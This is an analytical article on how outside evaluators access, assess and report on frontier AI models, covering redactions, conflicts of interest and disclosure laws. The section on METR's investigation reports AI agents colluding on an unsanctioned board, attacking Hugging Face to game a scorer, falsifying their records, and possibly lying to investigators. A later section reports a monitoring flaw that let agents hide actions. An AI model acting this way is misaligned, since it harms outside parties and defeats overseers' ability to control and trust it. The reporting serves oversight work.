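Deeper access to a model can help evaluators find rare failures that limited testing might miss. An evaluator who can only prompt the model may need thousands of attempts to notice a rare dangerous answer. One who can also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs may detect the risk much sooner, at least for short answers. Evaluators who can train the model further can imitate an attacker who has stolen it and can modify it.

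Charnock and colleagues wrote partly because the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice. They match the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative processes" to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively. On this reading, a developer could meet "best practice" with AL1, the lowest level, though they expect the standards to change.

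Developers have reasons to be careful about what they show evaluators. An evaluator can use a model's probabilities to work out the model's size and design, and someone who evaluates several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues think other industries already have suitable precautions against leaks. A developer can let evaluators run white-box tests through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. It can also give them temporary accounts, log every file they open, and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on its premises. Some of the more ambitious tools are still awkward to use. Secure enclaves, for example, let evaluators analyse a model without seeing its confidential details, but require everyone to be online at once. Most of these precautions are ordinary office security, though, so the risk of a leak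 seems to justify supervising evaluators more than excluding them.

### Four days with Astra

Developers seem to limit evaluators' time more than any other part of access. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, though an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the AEF-1 standard. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

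Evaluators who have only four days mostly have to run their existing tests, which roughly corresponds to the lightest of the UK institute's three tiers. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and repeat those that gave surprising results.

A longer evaluation costs the developer money, takes up staff time, and can delay a release while competitors catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms because they "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

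Evaluators can also avoid rushing by scheduling their work independently of releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular products and intends to repeat the assessments periodically. This approach also covers models that a company uses internally and never releases, but a product launched between two rounds could go unexamined for months.

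### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose

AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025, and Transluce's *Governance* describes the Forum as a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. SecureBio helped write the standard and has explained how it puts it into practice. In its public reports, SecureBio discloses:

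- which versions of the model it tested and for how long, and how any shortage of access or time probably affected its judgment of the risk
- which tests it ran, with what tools and settings, and the results
- whether it received funding for the work, and any other relevant conflicts of interest
- whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions

Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. SecureBio keeps control of the methods, the analysis and the writing.

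The standard seems to work mainly by warning readers. SecureBio's disclosure is how outsiders know that its time with Astra fell short. But a voluntary standard among evaluators cannot make a developer give them more time, and OpenAI released the model on schedule.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also thinks the standard cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluator's current work. Disclosure would not fix this second problem, because readers still couldn't tell whether that prospect had changed the report.

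### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine evidence of what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company did not pay them.

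METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had used the board, and 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with hacking tasks that turned out to be impossible, then looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had also tried to falsify their own records, and succeeded in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

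OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the text, the company had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The scope was a bigger limitation. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and METR focused on the last week. METR did not examine earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or the company's investigation and repairs. It also did not cover 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. The public account of that day comes from OpenAI's 51-page report, which nobody outside the company had verified when noze wrote about it.

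The investigators could not question the internal model most involved in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had far more material than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR said it could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

The report is still clearly better than having only OpenAI's account, and OpenAI had no obligation to invite anyone. But a statement about redactions covers only the questions the investigators were allowed to ask, so a developer that wants to avoid embarrassment may do better to narrow the scope of an investigation than to redact the report.

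### From employee-like access to signed agreements

After the attack, developers promised evaluators more lasting access than a six-day visit. On 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees. That day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do likewise, with "employee-like access".

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose the terms of their access. It also asked companies to embed several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differed. Under its conditions, an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer, which would seem to exclude Accenture as an evaluator at Anthropic.

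Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to the pledge. On 15 October Reuters reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

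Anthropic gives its other evaluators weaker rights than METR. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access.

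OpenAI had tried an embedded evaluation before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested how well the company monitored its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, Reuters reported. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. In a similar exercise earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and also found several new vulnerabilities.

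On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Besides the training question, it will examine whether strong tests can make models subvert their developers' intentions, whether models have tried to do so in internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have agreed only in principle on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
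- Transluce will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including its tests for deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which would make it a second-party evaluation.

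The table compares the reported terms of these agreements, with a dash where a term has not been reported.

| Agreement | Access | Duration | Contact with staff | Redaction | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Developer's veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July pilot) | Internal code and documentation | Three weeks | Some technical staff | Sensitive information | No | Full report stays internal |
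| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | – | – | – | – | Yes, over publication |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | – | – | Allowed | Yes, and challenge them | No |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Similar to the company's risk assessment teams | – | – | Narrowly defined | Yes, and challenge them | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records | Four months | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be included in talks with others | Confidential information | Yes, and explain their effect | Over what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
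| METR at OpenAI (November) | Model versions and records from one training run | – | – | Confidential information | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Several models, alignment tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Six weeks | Researchers who can provide context | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if they affected its conclusions | Over results on internal-only models |
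| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models | – | – | Confidential information | – | – |

None of OpenAI's agreements seems to give evaluators employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. Von Arx notes that none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers a primary job of an embedded evaluator.

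OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the November agreements are a first step or a retreat from the pledge.

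### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Permission to interview staff is much less useful if the staff are afraid to talk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

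Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that the company had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

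OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that all three safety researchers it fired had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a breach of trust and denied that it was about "safety concerns or speaking out".

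The public evidence does not settle the dispute. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and it may have legal reasons not to. The researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed, though they have described specific accusations and answered them. METR declined to comment.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage employees from cooperating with evaluators. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest choice is to tell METR as little as possible. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, keep its promise on embedded evaluators, and preserve its ability to monitor its models. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with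 these recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi replies that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and regards clear rules for employees as a key early test.

### Good and bad reasons to withhold

Some details would be dangerous for anyone to publish. A report on a model's biology skills might contain a usable step towards a weapon, so SecureBio withholds hazardous material. To decide what is hazardous, it uses a set of topics that models should refuse to discuss, or consults academics, civil society groups and governments. This is better than leaving the decision to the developer, which might judge material hazardous because it is embarrassing.

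Publishing security flaws is dangerous too, but usually only until they are fixed. While its agents could still escape monitoring, OpenAI had good reason to hide how they could do it. Once an outsider has confirmed that a flaw is fixed, there is much less reason to keep it secret.

Customer data should rarely cause a dispute, because an evaluator can usually describe what a model did without identifying the customer. Trade secrets are more difficult. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. If a developer changed a model's design so that it did more of its reasoning internally and less in readable text, an evaluator would need to know that monitoring had become less reliable. The evaluator could report this without disclosing the engineering details that competitors would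 want.

None of these reasons justifies withholding a finding merely because it makes the developer look bad. SecureBio does not let developers redact its results to conceal performance or unfavourable findings. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. One way to judge a proposed redaction is to ask what a reader could do with the information. If it would only make the reader think less of the company, the evaluator should publish it.

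Such rules are hard to enforce from outside because the public cannot see what the developer removed, so conclusions deserve more protection from deletion than evidence does. Stating that the monitoring system misses a serious kind of attack reveals very little, while publishing the code for the attack might reveal a lot. A developer that wants to delete the conclusion as well probably has a motive other than security.

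### Signalling that a redaction mattered

Evaluators can keep information confidential and still tell readers that something important was left out. METR does this with a standard statement on whether the developer removed anything important to METR's conclusions. If the developer did, METR can note the exception or omit the statement. Readers will notice the omission only if the evaluator normally includes such a statement, and the contract has to permit this approach. In the July pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions independently, so readers of the public summary could not tell how much was missing.

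Other agreements allow more specific warnings. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumors, and Apollo's right to report a refusal makes the rule harder for OpenAI to abuse.

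These warnings would be even more useful if evaluators said whether the missing evidence made the model look safer or more dangerous than the report suggests. "OpenAI removed evidence that affected our conclusion" could mean either.

Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than OpenAI's managers can read them. Transluce can also raise disputes about access or redactions with the committee. The committee's members can judge a redaction better than the public can, but they are still part of OpenAI's own governance.

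An accurate statement about redactions can still miss evidence that a company never put in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of an Anthropic risk report. METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. However, the report relied substantially on internal evidence that Anthropic had only summarised, including a staff survey and private tests, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let the participating companies approve which non-public information it could disclose. An evaluator working on those terms would have to report refusals as well as redactions to give readers a full account of what was withheld.

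### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Two state laws require developers to disclose some information regardless of what their contracts with evaluators allow. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet this last requirement by saying so.

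SB 53 lets developers redact these documents only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Developers initially decide what to redact, but an investigator could later compare the two versions.

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Large developers must regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

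New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Neither law requires developers to give outside evaluators access or gives evaluators a right to publish their findings.

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. This protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to act. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so an employee who warned METR directly could not count on it.

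## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act let developers pick their own outside evaluators and negotiate the fees. A contract can protect an evaluator's right to publish, but the evaluator may still worry that the developer won't invite it back.

### Losing independence without fraud

The fee is the most familiar reason an evaluator can become less independent, even if it takes no bribes and falsifies no results. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor has to wonder whether clients will stop hiring it after it publishes something unfavourable.

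Free computing power and continued access to unreleased models can have a similar effect, and only the developer can provide the access.

Other conflicts affect individual staff. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some evaluators come from AI companies and may be unable to sell their shares for some time after leaving, so they could be checking a company whose success would make them richer. Others might hope to work for a company they are evaluating, which can affect how they word a report even without a job offer.

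Friendships and shared offices, both of which METR has disclosed, can also make evaluators more willing to believe a developer's explanation of a strange result. These ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

The effects may be small. For example, an evaluator might report finding no evidence of danger when it would be more accurate to say it couldn't rule danger out.

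Readers can allow for an evaluator's conflict of interest only if they know about it. The non-profit Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, with OpenAI's support. According to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), Epoch did not reveal that support until 20 December 2024, and some people in the field alleged impropriety. FrontierMath is not a safety test, but a safety evaluator could just as easily disclose a sponsor late.

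Contracts can also restrict disclosure. The sample terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the agreement's terms as confidential, so an evaluator that signed them might need permission to reveal its fee.

### When a lenient report pays

A small model makes these incentives easier to compare. Suppose an evaluator cares only about money, which is unfair to most evaluators. A lenient report pays when

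d × V > p × L

Here V is the value of keeping the client, and d is how much more likely the evaluator is to keep the client after a lenient report than after a harsh one. The chance that someone exposes the leniency is p, and L is what the evaluator would lose if exposed.

The numbers in this example are invented. A client is worth $2 million in future profit to an evaluator. The evaluator has a 90% chance of keeping the client after a lenient report and a 50% chance after a harsh one, so leniency is worth 40% of $2 million, or $800,000. A lenient report also has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $6 million in fines and lost business, so the expected penalty is $300,000. Leniency therefore gains the evaluator an expected $500,000.

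| Reform (invented numbers) | Term that changes | Expected gain from leniency | Expected penalty | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $800,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| A regulator assigns evaluators | d falls from 40% to 0 | $0 | $300,000 | No |
| The evaluator refuses fees but values access at $1 million | V falls to $1 million | $400,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Rotation limits future work | V falls to $600,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 | No |
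| A second team often repeats the tests | p rises to 20% | $800,000 | $1.2 million | No |
| The government doubles the penalty | L rises to $12 million | $800,000 | $600,000 | Yes |

Doubling the penalty fails in this example because exposure is so unlikely. The penalty would have to exceed $16 million to make leniency unprofitable, and a small evaluator might go bankrupt before paying that much. Refusing fees also fails, because the developer still controls something the evaluator wants.

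Evaluators may own shares in a developer or hope to work there, and these conflicts of interest need rules separate from those on how evaluators are assigned. An evaluator who is a shareholder can gain from a lenient report even if a regulator made the assignment and will never repeat it.

The model leaves out conscience and the business that a reputation for honesty can attract. It also treats leniency as deliberate, although psychological research suggests that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests may be unable to stay impartial even if they want to.

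### The Gujarat experiment

A two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat combined several of these reforms. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which changed how auditors of industrial pollution were chosen and paid.

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to submit yearly audits by firms they chose and paid. The rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

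The audit system looked fairly strict on paper, but plants could shop for a favourable auditor. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were presumably reporting some readings they had never taken.

The researchers worked with the state regulator and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, selected at random, switched to a new system for 2009 and 2010:

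1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

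The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the researchers had the colleges back-check a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

False reporting was widespread under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, while back-checks found that 59% did. Seventy-three percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking too good.

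Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of readings within the limit by about 29 percentage points. Under the new system, they overstated it by about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants that were not paying them. The arrival of more honest firms under the new system therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

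About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. The researchers thought these readings were genuine, but when they capped them, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

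The dirtiest plants probably responded most because honest audits exposed them to the harshest penalties. The regulator seldom took its toughest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, when pollution was only slightly over the limit, but often did when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

The trial tested the new system as a package, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because without back-checks an auditor could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and without random assignment auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

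Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade over a longer period, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

### How far the results carry over to AI

In AI, as in Gujarat, the company being checked usually chooses the evaluator and often pays it. The trial is good evidence that this arrangement can distort reports and that the same people may report differently under better incentives. Rotation and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to prevent distortion, since Gujarat's old system had both.

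Random assignment would be harder in AI because there are few evaluators and clients. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms served hundreds of plants. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, 19 of them in partnership with developers. Eighteen of those 19 concerned only OpenAI, Anthropic or both. If only a few organisations can do a particular test, random assignment would soon send each one back to the same developer, so evaluators would still have a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

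Changing evaluators frequently could also waste expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. They add that evaluators in a concentrated market may have more to lose from a bad reputation, but that in the United States, concentration has not been enough to keep reporting reliable without government oversight.

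Back-checks would also be less conclusive for AI evaluations than for pollution audits. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest AI evaluators may get different scores because one is better at eliciting a model's abilities. A regulator could still pay a second team to rerun a sample of tests on the same version of a model, with the same tools and budget. Large unexplained differences would deserve investigation, but paying evaluators a bonus for matching the second team's results might discourage them from trying new methods.

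Even honest reports might change AI developers' behaviour less than they changed the behaviour of factories in Gujarat. The state's regulator could shut a plant that exceeded legal limits, whereas American developers mostly decide for themselves how to respond to a bad result. The trial therefore supports payment reform more strongly as a way to improve reports on AI than as a way to make AI safer.

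### How evaluators get their money

METR relies on donations and does not accept compensation for risk assessments. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, about five times the $13.6 million in contributions that CNBC found in METR's tax filing for 2024. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes an earlier award of about $17 million through a collaborative funding initiative.

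METR names foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. This funding makes it easier for METR to refuse a bad contract, but developers still give it significant amounts of free computing power.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if these made up less than half its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". According to METR's *Why donate?*, it no longer accepts donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

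Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, at least until the field has better funding arrangements. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses payments that depend on the outcome and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on that company's evaluation.

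Apollo's rules deal well with shares and with fees that depend on a particular result. They do less about repeat business, because an evaluator paid a flat fee may still want another contract. METR's approach removes the fee but makes METR rely on donors. Under either policy, the evaluator still needs developers to grant access to their models.

In OpenAI's embedded pilot, METR is probably unpaid and Apollo is probably paid, judging by their usual policies. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered all its third-party assessors compensation, directly or through credits for using its models, and that some declined. It also said payment never depended on the results. The terms that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire agreed to in November may differ from these general policies.

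### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation. The evaluators come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic justified the payment by saying the work was important and urgent. It acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

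The evaluation fee may matter less than the other business between Anthropic and Accenture. On 9 December 2025, they announced a joint business group built around Claude (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture*, 2025). According to Anthropic, about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The companies also planned to sell a joint product to help businesses adopt Claude for software development, develop versions for regulated industries, and jointly fund a centre for designing new products.

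Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in customers' trust in Claude. If its evaluators found a serious safety problem, it could hurt sales in another part of the company. In the model, V would include the value of the partnership as well as future evaluation fees. The evaluators may be sincere and may work separately from the sales staff, but both groups have the same parent company. NPR reported that neither company addressed this conflict in its press release about the evaluation.

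Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, but its size makes it more independent only if a harsh report would not put its other business with Anthropic at risk. A public promise from Anthropic not to retaliate would help a little, but outsiders could not easily check whether Anthropic kept it.

### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy for evaluators' conflicts of interest deals with some of them and leaves others.

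| Remedy | Conflict it reduces | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy on developers | One developer's power to reward or punish an evaluator through fees | Developers may influence the fund together, and each still controls access |
| Public funding | Dependence on developers' money | Pressure from politicians who control the budget |
| Assignment by a regulator | Competition to be the most lenient | Shares, friendships and hopes of a job |
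| Rotation | Dependence on a long relationship with one client | Hopes of a later contract with the same developer |
| Cooling-off periods | Hopes of moving straight to a job at the developer | Friendships, and hopes of a job later |
| Philanthropic funding | Dependence on fees | Donors' influence and the need for developers' goodwill |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay evaluators. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million based on 2025 figures. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, even $10 million could pay for several AAL-2 audits.

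One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum to provide the first money for a fund to pay evaluators, with an independent non-profit running it with input from industry and civil society. The fund must be independent of the Forum because the Forum's members would be the companies under review. If contributions were voluntary, a developer unhappy with its evaluator could stop contributing. A compulsory levy would solve that problem, provided the developers could not control the body that spent the money.

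Public money avoids the levy's dependence on industry but brings back the political pressures and small budgets that affect government testers. A fund with guaranteed income for several years would be less exposed to these problems than one that needed new approval every year. The government could also pay academics or civil society groups. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that both can act as evaluators.

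Donations already allow METR to work without fees, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Philanthropy can also make an evaluator dependent on a donor instead of a client. For example, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The preferences of a donor's staff can affect what an organisation studies even if the donor does not interfere. METR's donation page bars gifts from developers' employees but does not mention outside investors, whose wealth may also depend on a developer's success.

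Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must. Rotation by itself did little in Gujarat, but it might still help in AI if a second team reviewed the first team's work when it took over. It would be expensive if each new evaluator spent months learning how a developer's systems worked.

Cooling-off periods would stop evaluators from joining a developer for some time after assessing it. A short ban might not deter someone who could wait, while a long one could put off good candidates in a field that already struggles to recruit. A reasonable compromise might be to apply the ban only to people who lead an evaluation or sign its conclusions. Everyone else would have to disclose job talks with the developer and leave the project when those talks begin.

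The Gujarat results support combining several of these measures. An independent fund could choose the evaluator and set a fee that covers the work, and a regulator could pay another team to repeat a sample of the tests. Evaluators would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, because donors and funds cannot provide it. The EU's AI Office can already request access for independent experts it appoints. A similar power elsewhere would probably increase METR's independence more than another $71 million in donations.

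## Using evaluation results across borders

The European AI Office can request access to a model because EU law applies to any developer that offers its models in the EU. Most other governments have no such power over a foreign developer, and many would struggle to test a frontier model even with access. They have to decide whether to rely on a test that a company or evaluator in another country has already run.

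### What makes a foreign test usable

Governments already accept many foreign tests of ordinary products. A country that imports kettles, for example, may accept an electrical safety test from a foreign laboratory instead of testing the kettles again. This works when five conditions hold:

1. Both countries use a common method, so they agree on what the test measures and how to score it.
2. An accreditation body has checked that the laboratory is competent and independent.
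3. The laboratory protects its evidence from tampering, including a record of exactly which product it tested.
4. The importing country has agreed to mutual recognition, meaning that it accepts results from laboratories accredited abroad.
5. A failed test has a consequence, such as a ban on selling the kettle.

These conditions are harder to meet for AI models. A factory may make the same kettle for years, while a developer can change a model or its filters the day after a test. The evidence can also be too dangerous to share in full. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a suggestion from Canada's AI institute that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold hazardous test material and details of successful jailbreaks.

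A government can also accept another country's measurement without accepting its decision. Suppose the British institute finds that a model can take over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Kenya might trust that number but consider the model more dangerous than Britain does, perhaps because Kenyan hospitals run older software. Accepting only the measurement would save Kenya the cost of a test and leave the decision with a government that Kenyans can vote out.

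Most of this chain is missing for frontier models. Some common methods exist, and California is writing rules for recognising evaluators, but no government seems to have agreed to accept another's dangerous-capability tests in place of its own.

### The Network's new name and first guidance

The closest thing to an international testing organisation is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States set up in November 2024. China, India and Brazil are not members. In late 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

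The purpose also changed, and the members now focus on the science of evaluation, which they present as a way to build trust in AI and help businesses and governments adopt it. Better measurement also helps people looking for dangers, so the change may matter less than it seems. But an organisation that wants to encourage adoption might be less willing to publicise an alarming result.

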